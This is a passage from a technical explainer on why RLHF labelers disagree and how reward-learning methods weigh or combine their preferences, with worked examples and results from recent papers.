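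Suppose half the labelers like long answers and the other half dislike them just as strongly. In any pair, each answer gets 50% of the choices, as it would if the labelers were guessing. Now suppose each labeler picks one of three answers: short, medium or long. Labelers who like length score them −2, 0 and 2, and the others score them 2, 0 and −2. In the three-way version of the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of picking an answer is proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, so the short and long answers each get 44% of the choices and the medium one gets 12%, whereas guessing would give each a third.

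The general theorem comes from a 2012 econometrics paper by Jeremy Fox and co-authors. It assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the answers vary along all of those features, and that the company doesn't show particular answers to particular types of people. In this model a guesser is someone whose weights are all zero, so three-way choices still don't separate careless labelers from indifferent ones.

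The method also needs a lot of data. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each person made one choice between phrases from a personality test. An algorithm then sorted the people into types and trained a model for each type. For the two opposite personalities, the best model matched 58% of held-out choices after training on three-way choices, compared with 52% and 55% after training on two-way choices. Models trained with the true personality labels matched 76% and 77%.

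Many comparisons from each labeler can also reveal the types, but the number needed grows with the number of features, and a realistic reward model has a very large number of features. A company that has its labelers rank several answers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, already collects the three-way information, but it loses that information if it splits the rankings into anonymous pairs.

### Repeats, reversals and new wording

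Repeating a comparison takes one extra label. The little evidence available suggests that people often change their minds. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 comparisons of chatbot answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. When the first preference was only slight, this fell to 59% (17 of 29). Some of the changed judgments may have moved only to "about the same", which the scale allowed. The researchers then tested their models only on comparisons where someone had found one answer much better.

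Labelers are more consistent on other judgments. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), labelers rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again much later, with the order reversed, no rating moved by more than one point, though that is a lenient standard on so short a scale. The same labelers agreed poorly with each other about similarity of meaning, scoring 0.33 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When labelers are each consistent over time but disagree with one another, they probably interpret the question differently.

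Reversing the order of the answers when a comparison is repeated costs nothing more, and it exposes labelers who always pick the first answer, because they contradict themselves every time. Without repeats, a company that randomizes the order can still check how often each labeler picks the first answer. A labeler with no such habit would pick it 30 or more times in a batch of 40 comparisons only about once in 900 batches.

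Careful labelers show order effects too. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), 94 people in the US rated pairs of chatbot answers, which they read or heard one after the other. The second answer scored an estimated 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. When people reading text picked a winner, their two ratings differed by 42 points on average, so an effect this small would change the winner only when the ratings were close. Other studies have found an advantage for the first answer, which is a reason to randomize the order instead of subtracting a fixed correction.

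Whether people read the answers or listened to them made much more difference. With about nine people rating each answer, readers and listeners favored the same answer on only 53 of 100 prompts, though they agreed more often when both groups had a clear favorite.

Rewording the question takes more work, since someone has to write a second version with the same meaning. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten freelance labelers rated 650 items under differently worded instructions. Their agreement was about 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement. The paper cites an earlier study in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement from 0.81 to 0.72, even though the labelers confirmed the task was the same.

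The wording of a question can be used to influence how people label. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compared the plain question "Which path do you prefer?" with versions designed to make people choose in the way a particular reward-fitting formula assumes. The effect on their choices was fairly small, but the rewards learned from the reworded questions led to near-optimal behavior more often. A label that changes with the wording may therefore come from a careful person answering a different question. If so, the company should fix the instructions before it blames the labeler.

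### When there may be no preference to find

People will answer survey questions even when they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when the same people were asked about the same political issues at different times, their answers were barely correlated. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many RLHF labels likewise don't reflect a preference, and that companies should check for this before deciding how to combine labels.

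They distinguish three kinds of answer. A non-attitude comes from someone with no view at all, and the company should drop it or give it less weight. A constructed preference is one the labeler forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. It contains some information, but a different setting might have produced a different answer. A genuine preference is stable over time and across wordings, and it is the only kind for which it makes sense to ask how to represent people who differ. They separate these from measurement artifacts, which occur when the labeler misunderstood or rushed the task.

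Their evidence comes from two datasets. In the first, PRISM, people rated chatbot replies on a 100-point slider. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them (20%) the ratings were at least 15 points apart. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at both 87 and 54.

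Forty-four of the 136 were exact repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because all 44 were already inconsistent, the 57% classed as non-attitudes doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. The class also depended on the content of the exchange. A changed rating counts as a non-attitude if the exchange was a greeting, and usually as a constructed preference if it was about a disputed topic. This is a sensible way to sort examples, but it doesn't show what the labelers were thinking.

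In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests were. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording, and 17% of the time a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The less consistent half of the labelers rated requests 13 points less harmful on average than the other half did. Removing the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

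Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the labels toward leniency. Another possible explanation is that labelers who rate almost everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. A filter for consistency would then favor the harshest labelers, whether or not they read more carefully. The paper does not show whether filtering produces a better reward model.

Both datasets also contain ratings, while RLHF mostly uses choices. A labeler whose ratings of both answers drift down by 20 points between Monday and Thursday will still pick the same answer. No consistency test can detect that one labeler always takes "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean kind, because both would answer repeated questions consistently. To find this difference, the company has to interview labelers or look for patterns across groups.

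### Comparing people within and across groups

Comparing groups takes the most work, because it requires many labelers per prompt and some knowledge of who they are. If two people from the same group disagree as often as two people from different groups, group membership doesn't explain the disagreement. If people agree much more within groups than across them, carelessness is an unlikely cause, unless one group worked under worse conditions.

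Agreement also varies by subject. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.50 on law and regulation but 0.35 on the arts. Because the experts all came from one pool of 16, this gap seems more likely to reflect differences in taste than in care.

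The paper treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling on how well any model could predict these labels. That would be right if experts always agreed on some pairs and chose at random on the others. If instead all the pairs were equally contested, a model that always chose the more popular report would match a randomly chosen expert 83% of the time.

Averaging ratings from more labelers makes the result more reliable but doesn't explain why the labelers disagree. In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, the reliability of one person's rating of a text answer was 0.24, on a scale where 1 means that ratings depend entirely on the answer. The average of about nine people's ratings reached 0.74. But this measure counts both lasting differences in taste and careless mistakes as error.

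Two large public datasets record who gave each label. The table compares them with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, which does not record this.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Labelers | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per labeler | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Labelers per prompt | 1 | 1 | 10 or more on 2,582 prompts |
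| Records who gave each label | No | Yes | Yes |

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the US and UK censuses. Each person held up to six conversations, some on any subject they chose and others on their values or a controversial topic. In each conversation, up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the person rated each answer.

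Participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were much more divided on whether it should reflect their own values (average 54, standard deviation 26). In the US sample, the most popular model was people's first choice in 45% of the conversations where it appeared, usually against three others. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but whichever single model is chosen, most people would prefer another.

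The ranking of models also changed with the group. One model dropped seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven in Africa. Some of this could be chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so a difference between two groups may reflect what they asked. But preferences still differed among people who had asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists.

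*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) removed that problem by showing everyone the same answers. It surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. Three expressed different values, for instance secular, traditional or a balance of the two, and the fourth was a model's default reply. In every country, preferences spread widely around the balanced position.

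Part of that spread would appear even if everyone clicked at random. Each person saw only about seven prompts on each of the two main value scales. If random choices were scored 0 for one pole, 1 for the other and 0.5 for the middle, people's averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. Scoring each person separately on two halves of the prompts can test whether the differences reflect real values. If they do, people who score high on one half will tend to score high on the other, a pattern that random clicking would not produce.

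Zhang and colleagues then found that 21 language models, answering the same prompts in English, gave answers that matched only 41% of people's preferences. For most prompts, none of the four answers sampled from one model was traditional. Labelers comparing such answers can't express a preference between secular and traditional values. If they split 60 to 40, the split reflects differences in style or random choices.

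Asking one model for four answers that represent diverse values raised the share of prompts with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, whose labelers also explained 44% of their choices in writing. Such explanations are another way to tell labelers who have reasons for a minority view from those who are careless.

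This remedy has the model write each answer to differ from the others, which conflicts with the earlier advice to compare answers drawn independently from the reference policy. Those comparisons protect a pooled reward from its worst failures. A company could use diverse sets to find where people disagree, and independent samples from the reference policy to fit the reward.

### Giving each answer a range of scores

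HH-RLHF and many datasets like it don't record labelers' identities, so none of the tests that follow a person or a group will work on them. For such data, a company can use Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning, which dates from 2023. It gives each answer $y$ a bell curve of scores, with mean $m(y)$ and standard deviation $s(y)$. The loss for a comparison in which a labeler picked $y^+$ over $y^-$ is

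$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{m(y^+) - m(y^-)}{\sqrt{s(y^+)^2 + s(y^-)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that a random draw from the first curve exceeds one from the second. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the chance is 92%. With standard deviations of 2, it falls to 64%.

A single pair can't reveal the spread, because a small gap between means with little spread also gives 64%. Estimating the spread requires comparing an answer with many others. An answer that half of people love and half hate will win about half the time against good and bad answers alike, and the fit can match those results only if that answer has a wide curve.

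To summarize a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt a standard measure from regression:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[m(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[m(y)] + \mathbb{E}[s(y)^2]}$$

$r^2$ is the share of the variation in scores that depends on the answer itself. The rest comes from hidden context, such as who the labeler was or what instructions they had. In HH-RLHF, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels. It fell to 0.53 on the two combined, even though the model's input didn't indicate that the data mixed two instructions.

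The $r^2$ value is useful only for comparing datasets under the same version of the method, because there is no absolute threshold for a good value. A second version, which spreads probability over a fixed list of scores instead of assuming a bell curve, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 on the same data. A value of 0.53 thus indicates mixed instructions in one version and a single instruction in the other.

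Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested whether the spread could make a reward safer. They used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward scored the harmful answer above a safe one. They measured helpfulness as agreement with labelers on harmless prompts.

| Reward | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with helpfulness labels |
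|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| List of scores, both, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, both, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The range of scores helped only when Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked answers by the bottom of it. A harmful answer that follows the user's request scores well on one instruction and badly on the other, so its curve is wide and its 1st percentile is low. This cautious ranking cut the rate from 25.1% to 13.4% but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points. The bell-curve version cut the rate only to 20.3%. They tested how the rewards rank prepared answers and didn't train a chatbot on those rewards.

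Caution works well when low scores represent harm, but it backfires in the Pell Grant example. The 1st percentile is −1 for mentioning the grant and 0 for leaving it out, so the cautious reward is higher for leaving it out, even though mentioning it has the higher average utility.

A wide curve also doesn't show why people disagree, since random clicking and opposing values both widen it. Shirali and colleagues proved in 2025 that without information about labelers, no method that minimizes an average loss over the comparisons can reliably estimate how much people's preferences vary, even with unlimited data. Distributional preference learning, which is such a method, gets an estimate by assuming a shape for the curves and treating the scores of two answers as independent, although one person's opinions of two answers are often linked. It is therefore best used to choose which answers a company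 should include in its repeats and interviews.

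## Combining labelers who honestly differ

Once a company has some idea why its labelers disagree, it has to decide how much each label should count. Most published methods give more weight to labelers who seem more reliable. This works well when some labelers are careless, but when people honestly differ, it can leave a careful minority with little influence.

### Weighting labelers by reliability

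The standard procedure dates from 1979, when the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate the right answers and each person's error rates from the same data. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to preference labels. They assume that every comparison has one true result, which is A, B or a tie, and that nobody observes it directly. The procedure then runs as follows:

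1. Guess the true result of each comparison, for example by majority vote.
2. For each labeler, estimate how often they give each label when the truth is A, when it is B and when it is a tie. These nine frequencies form the labeler's confusion matrix.
3. Use the matrices to recompute how probable each result is for each comparison.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, counting uncertain results in proportion to their probability.

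Step 3 uses the formula

$$\Pr(\text{truth of comparison } i \text{ is } t) \;\propto\; \rho_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$$

where $\rho_t$ is how common result $t$ is overall, $y_{ij}$ is labeler $j$'s label, and $C^{(j)}_{t,y}$ is the chance that labeler $j$ gives label $y$ when the truth is $t$. No round makes the observed labels less probable, though the procedure can settle on a solution that isn't the best one.

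Suppose there are no ties, A and B are equally common, and labeler $j$ is right with probability $a_j$ whichever is true. The formula then becomes a weighted vote:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(A)}{\Pr(B)} = \sum_j s_{ij}\,\ln\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}$$

with $s_{ij} = +1$ for a vote for A and $-1$ for a vote for B. A labeler who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, and a coin-flipper gets zero. If one 90% labeler works with four 60% labelers, their simple majority is right 79% of the time. The weighted vote always follows the best labeler, so it is right 90% of the time.

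In the painkiller example, the same formula let the pharmacists outvote a larger group, but the designer knew everyone's accuracy. Dawid and Skene's procedure has to infer accuracy from how well labelers agree.

### Reliability inside the reward model

Dawid and Skene's procedure treats each comparison separately, so it needs several labels on each. A reward model can carry information from one comparison to another, and so can learn about a labeler who shares no comparisons with anyone. There are two common ways to add reliability to it. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes Crowd-BT, a 2013 extension of the Bradley-Terry model in which labeler $k$ reports their judgment correctly with probability $\eta_k$ and reverses it otherwise:

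$$P_k(A \succ B) = \eta_k\,\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma\big(r(B)-r(A)\big)$$

The alternative keeps the ordinary formula but multiplies the score gap by a choice precision, $\beta_k$, specific to each labeler. This suits people who skim, whereas Crowd-BT suits people who misclick. With a score gap of 8, a labeler with $\eta_k = 0.9$ under Crowd-BT still picks the worse answer 10% of the time, but one with $\beta_k = 0.5$ under the precision model does so only 2% of the time. The precision model also multiplies each label's effect on the reward by $\beta_k$, so labels from someone whose $\beta_k$ is close to zero hardly change it.

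*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) lets $\beta_k$ go below zero, so that the model reverses the choices of a labeler who consistently opposes the learned reward. But only the product of $\beta_k$ and the score gap affects the predictions, so changing the sign of every score and every $\beta_k$ fits the data equally well. The labels alone therefore can't determine which labelers are reliable. Hosseini and colleagues start with a reward of zero for everything, which makes the first training step an ordinary pooled fit and lets the larger group of labelers determine the sign of the reward.

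Their method found the right direction in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable labelers and one opposed labeler, but in none of the runs with one reliable labeler and three opposed ones. In tests of every mix of reliable, random and opposed labelers in a group of ten, it succeeded about 99% of the time when the reliable labelers outnumbered the opposed ones.

### What the newer methods gain

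Several recent methods estimate reliability while they train the language model. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the Crowd-BT formula. If the current model gives the labeler's pick a probability $p$ of being the better answer, their confidence in the label is

$$\frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k + (1-p)(1-\eta_k)}$$

If the model assigns a 20% probability that the labeler's pick is better, the confidence that the label is correct is 69% for a labeler with reliability 0.9 and 27% for one with reliability 0.6. The training loss weights the label by this confidence and the reversed label by the remainder. The labeler's reliability is then updated to the average confidence in their labels, and the cycle repeats.

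Huang and colleagues instead run Dawid and Skene's procedure first, drop the comparisons it classifies as ties, and give more weight to those on which reliable labelers agree. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, weight each comparison without regard to who labeled it. They trust a label with a weight of 1, ignore one with a weight of ½, and reverse one with a weight of 0. Any label that matches the model's preference, or conflicts with it only mildly, keeps a weight of exactly 1.

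The table compares each method with ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO).

| Method | Training data | Ordinary DPO | With weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | MultiPref, 227 human labelers | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Huang and colleagues | MultiPref, helpfulness labels only | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| Luo and colleagues | 19,852 comparisons, 20% of labels reversed at random | 41.7% | 53.7% |

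The first two rows give win rates for Llama-3-8B against a reference model, judged by a language model and adjusted for answer length. The last row gives win rates for a smaller model against the same model trained by DPO on unreversed labels.

These gains are real but depend on the setup. Cao and colleagues' largest gain was 7 points, from 28.5% to 35.5%, on a dataset without labeler identities. That result required starting every reliability at 0.9. Starting at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 gave between 30.9% and 31.4%, so most of the gain came from the choice of starting value. Huang and colleagues improved 32 of 36 results across two models, two datasets and three training methods. But one dataset didn't identify its labelers, so they treated each position in the list of labels as if it were one person. Luo and colleagues' method also won 52.8% of the time when no labels had been reversed, so not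 all of its advantage came from correcting reversed labels.

It is also hard to tell from single labels which comparisons are wrong. With a true score gap of 2, an honest labeler picks the lower-scoring answer 12% of the time, and that label looks exactly like an error. Luo and colleagues prove that finding every reversed label among $n$ comparisons requires gaps of about $\ln n$. For 10,000 comparisons that is 9.2, and at that gap a labeler almost never picks the worse answer. In their language-model tests, at least half of the labels their method flagged had not been reversed.

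None of these tests could have detected harm to a minority, because one automated judge scored all the answers by a single standard. A model that had stopped serving 30% of its users could still have scored well. Huang and colleagues' procedure also raised the share of MultiPref comparisons classed as ties from 12% to 29%, then discarded the ties. If labelers honestly disagree, some of those discarded comparisons contain the most information about how their preferences differ.

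### How weighting silences a careful minority

Suppose ten careful labelers judge the same 100 comparisons. On 50 of them, everyone picks the same answer. On the other 50, seven labelers pick A and three pick B because they value different things.

Dawid and Skene's procedure starts from the majority vote. Scored against it, the seven are right every time and the three are right 50% of the time. The log-odds weight for 50% is

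$$\ln\frac{0.5}{0.5} = 0$$

so the procedure treats the three as coin-flippers. If it caps the accuracy of the seven at 99% to avoid an infinite weight, each of them gets 4.6. A vote of 7 to 3 becomes 7 to 0 on every contested comparison, and further rounds only confirm it. Labeler-specific precision gives the same result when the score gaps are similar on the two halves, since the three agree with the reward as often as they oppose it.

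The minority keeps some influence when it disagrees on fewer comparisons. If the three differ from the majority on only 20 comparisons out of 100, each gets a weight of 1.4, and their share of the total weight falls from 30% to 11%. If they differ on 60, each gets a weight of $-0.4$, and the procedure counts their votes for the opposite option, even on the 40 comparisons where everyone agrees.

On the contested comparisons, a model trained on the pooled reward at $\tau = 1$ from an even reference policy would give B 30% of the time, which would at least preserve the split. After reliability weighting, the model would almost never give B.

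A company can prevent this by measuring reliability without using the contested comparisons. On golden questions and repeated comparisons, the three do as well as the seven, so all ten get equal weight. The company can also check whether low-scoring labelers agree with one another. Two labelers clicking at random agree half the time, while any two of the three agree on everything. Such agreement rules out random clicking, but it doesn't prove that a minority is sincere, because labelers who all pick the longer answer also agree.

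Weighting by agreement is justified if each comparison has an answer that is right for everyone and labelers make their mistakes independently. The first condition holds for the medication dose but not for the tone of a condolence message. The second can fail even on questions of fact if labelers share tools. Suppose three of five labelers paste every question into the same chatbot, which is right 60% of the time, while the other two work alone and are right 90% of the time. The three always form the majority, so they appear perfect. The other two each agree with the majority only 58% of the time and get a weight of 0.3 each. The weighted vote is right 60% of the time, while either of these two alone would be right 90% of the time.

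Labels can be judged against a small trusted set instead of by how well labelers agree. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) calculate how slightly changing the weight of each training comparison would change the finished reward model's error on the trusted set, then adjust the weights to reduce that error. They trained on 155,577 comparisons from users of the leaderboard Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), with 6,796 comparisons on science, mathematics and coding as the trusted set. Compared with equal weights, the adjusted weights lowered the loss on separate comparisons of the same kind as the trusted set by 15%.

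This method suits a company that wants labelers to stand in for its designers, because the designers can label the trusted set. It also makes the choice of objective visible in who labels that set. If only the seven do, the method will learn to discount the three on contested comparisons, whereas if all ten do, the 70-to-30 split becomes part of the target.

### Separate rewards, combined afterwards

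A company that wants to maximize average utility can fit one reward for each labeler or group and average them. Shirali and colleagues recommend using the average to relabel the comparisons and training on the new labels with DPO. This avoids reinforcement learning, uses all the data and converges to the right policy if the company can learn each group's reward. It requires an extra reward model for each group.

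As a real example, they used a Pew survey question that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next car. They estimated separate rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda score ranked the third of the four options highest, although each group ranked it only second or third. The weighted average of the groups' rewards ranked "not at all likely" highest.

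The company needs to know which group each label came from, and it needs many labels from each group. In the PRISM dataset, half the participants gave 19 comparisons or fewer, far too few to train a reward model for each person. Grouping people helps, but the company must then choose the groups or infer them from the labelers' choices. Chidambaram and colleagues found it difficult to infer groups even with three simulated personalities.

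Strong preferences are especially hard to measure. In the Pell Grant example, low-income students pick the answer with the grant all but once in 22,000 comparisons. After 20 comparisons, the company would probably have seen no exceptions. The maximum-likelihood gap is then infinite, so it has to add something to keep the estimate finite. Adding half a vote to each side gives a gap of

$$\ln\frac{20.5}{0.5} = 3.7$$

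The estimated average utility of mentioning the grant is then $0.2 \times 3.7 - 0.8 \times 1 = -0.06$, which has the wrong sign. With 1,000 comparisons, the estimated gap is 7.6 and the average is 0.72, well short of the true 1.2. Comparisons with answers of intermediate value would help, because the company could estimate the large gap by adding up several smaller ones. The earlier problem of scale remains, since a group that reads more carefully will seem to have stronger preferences.

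### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and co-authors proposed in 2024, replaces the average with the lowest group reward. For each prompt $x$ its objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r_u(x,y) \;-\; \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $r_u$ is the reward of group $u$. If the company doesn't know the groups, the method infers them by alternating between assigning labelers to groups and fitting each group's reward. Its inventors reported that it raised win rates for minority groups by more than 33%, in tests with simulated preferences.

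Suppose the seven labelers value A at 1 and B at 0, and the three value A at 0 and B at 1. Without the KL penalty, average utility is highest when the model always gives A. MaxMin-RLHF gives each answer half the time, so each group's expected utility is 0.5. It would do the same if the minority were one labeler in a thousand, because its objective doesn't depend on group size.

This makes the result very sensitive to how the company draws the groups. A cluster of careless labelers is especially harmful because their random choices produce a reward of about zero for every answer. If every other group gains, the minimum stays at zero and the objective stops rewarding further improvement, so the company should remove careless labelers before it looks for groups. The result also depends on the choice of zero points, as the Pell Grant example showed.

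### Correcting the loss instead

Training a reward model for every group takes a lot of resources, so Shirali and colleagues looked for changes to DPO's loss that would make it target average utility directly. They found two, which need very different amounts of information.

The cheaper one is a first-order correction. Let $\Delta_u$ be the utility gap between A and B for a labeler of type $u$, and $\bar\Delta$ its average. Ordinary DPO assumes that A's win rate is $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$. When labelers differ, a closer approximation is

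$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma(\Delta_u)\big] \;\approx\; \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_u)$$

The extra term accounts for the bend in the logistic curve. To estimate the variance, the company must know which pairs of labels came from the same person. A second model learns how often one person would make both choices. The company uses this to calculate $\mathrm{Var}(p_u)$, the lasting disagreement that repeated comparisons measure. It then divides $\mathrm{Var}(p_u)$ by $\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2$ to convert it to the utility scale.

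Suppose half the labelers value A over B by 2 and the other half are indifferent. The average gap is 1. A wins 69% of comparisons, from which ordinary DPO learns a gap of 0.80. The corrected formula gives 1.01.

When labelers differ more widely, the approximation fails. For the Pell Grant with $\beta = 1$, the true average gap is $+1.2$, but the ordinary fit gives $-0.34$. Solving the corrected formula for the same 41.5% win rate gives three answers, about $-1.9$, $-0.55$ and $+2.5$. Training that starts from the ordinary fit would move to $-0.55$, further in the wrong direction. The correction can restore a gap that disagreement has shrunk, but it can't reliably reverse a wrong sign.

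Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in a small simulation with 40 prompts, 40 answers and three types of user. Ordinary DPO favored a compromise answer, while the corrected version favored the answers with the highest average utility. They didn't test the correction on a language model.

Their other loss converges to the right policy however widely people differ, but it needs a label from every type of user on every comparison, with all types equally common. It then uses only the comparisons on which all of them agree. If each type chooses independently by the Bradley-Terry model,

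$$\frac{\Pr(\text{all pick A})}{\Pr(\text{all pick B})} = \prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}$$

so the log odds among unanimous comparisons are the sum of everyone's utility gaps. Dividing by the number of types gives the average.

For the Pell Grant, the company could ask four high-income students and one low-income student each time. Their gaps add up to $-4 + 10 = 6$, and the average, $6/5$, is the correct 1.2. But all five agree in only about one in 190 comparisons, so the company would pay for about 950 labels for each comparison it can use. If students always picked the answer they preferred, the five would never agree, and the method would learn nothing about the grant.

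Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of labeler, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the best policy must ignore every comparison on which labelers disagree.

They tried the unanimous loss on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of labeler, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The learned reward ranked 93.9% of test comparisons in line with the true average, up from 89.6%. For models trained directly on the comparisons, the same measure rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. To build the training set, however, they sampled the three types' choices on each comparison repeatedly until all three agreed. A company can't do that with real people, so the test measures the benefit of unanimous labels but not how much extra labeling is needed to get them.

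### A set of rewards that keeps the split

A company that doesn't want a single compromise can use pairwise calibrated rewards, which Daniel Halpern, Evi Micha and two co-authors proposed in 2025. The method trains a set of reward functions so that, for every pair of answers A and B, the share of functions that score A higher matches the share of labelers who prefer A. For the contested comparisons above, seven out of ten functions would score A higher and three would score B higher. The company can train a separate policy on each function, then offer users a choice among the policies or draw one at random, which would give A 70% of the time.

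The method needs several labels per comparison, or a good estimate of the split, but no labeler identities or predefined groups. A small set of functions can provably represent a varied population fairly well, and in experiments the trained sets matched labelers' splits better than the alternatives tested. By a rough calculation, twenty functions drawn at random from the population would reproduce a 70% share with a standard error of 10 percentage points, and a hundred would reduce that to 4.6.

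Matching the split on each pair doesn't show which labelers dissented. The same three people might dissent on all 50 contested comparisons, or a different three might dissent each time. Every split is 70 to 30 in both cases, but only the first case has a minority with a consistent outlook that a separate policy could serve. The method also doesn't measure how strongly people hold their preferences, and it would preserve a split caused by careless clicking as faithfully as one caused by real disagreement.

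### Response times as a measure of intensity

People tend to choose faster when they strongly prefer one option. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to estimate average utility from anonymous labelers who each make a single choice.

They rely on the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe quick decisions. A labeler's leaning starts at zero and moves randomly as they think, with a steady drift $v$ toward the answer they value more. The drift equals the utility gap. When the leaning reaches $+b$, the labeler picks A, and when it reaches $-b$, they pick B. The chance of picking A is $\sigma(2bv)$, so without the times this is the Bradley-Terry model with choice precision $\beta = 2b$. The average decision time is

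$$\frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

which keeps falling as the preference gets stronger, even after the choices have become almost certain.

In the earlier Pell Grant example, students with opposing interests and a second population who would all lose 0.34 produced identical choices. But their decision times differ when $b = 0.5$, with time in the model's own units.

| Students | Utility gap | Pick the grant | Average decision time |
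|---|---|---|---|
| High-income, 80% of the original population | −1 | 26.9% | 0.23 |
| Low-income, 20% of the original population | 10 | 99.995% | 0.05 |
| Original population overall | 1.2 | 41.5% | 0.19 |
| Second population, everyone alike | −0.34 | 41.5% | 0.25 |

Echenique and colleagues convert each choice and time into a number whose average is the average utility gap, however preferences vary:

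$$\frac1n \sum_i z_i\, w_b(t_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is $+1$ for A and $-1$ for B, and $t_i$ is the decision time. For quick decisions, the weight $w_b(t)$ is close to $b/t - 1/b$. With $b = 0.5$, a choice made in 0.05 time units has a weight of 8, and one made in 0.25 units has a weight of 0.31. The method estimates $b$ from the fastest responses, so the company doesn't need to know it beforehand. If the model holds and utility is linear in known features of the answers, enough data identifies the best answer and distortion falls to 1, which choices alone can't guarantee.

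In simulations, the new estimator's error kept shrinking as the data grew, while the error of an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit levelled off. A second test used 13,793 real choices by 98 people, between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later, to estimate the average weights they gave to money and delay. With 5,000 anonymous choices, both methods came close to the direction of the target weights: the new estimate was off by about 4 degrees and the ordinary fit by 6 or 7. The target came from Bradley-Terry fits to each person's choices, so it isn't an independent measure of what people wanted.

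Comparing chatbot answers is different because most of the time goes into reading, and long answers take longer whatever the labeler thinks of them. Even a short delay matters, since adding 0.05 units to a decision that took 0.05 units cuts its weight in the formula from 8 to 3. Labelers also differ in caution. One with $b = 1$ takes on average more than three times as long as one with $b = 0.5$ to act on a preference of strength 1, and so would seem to care less. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but they haven't tested the method on judgments of model answers.

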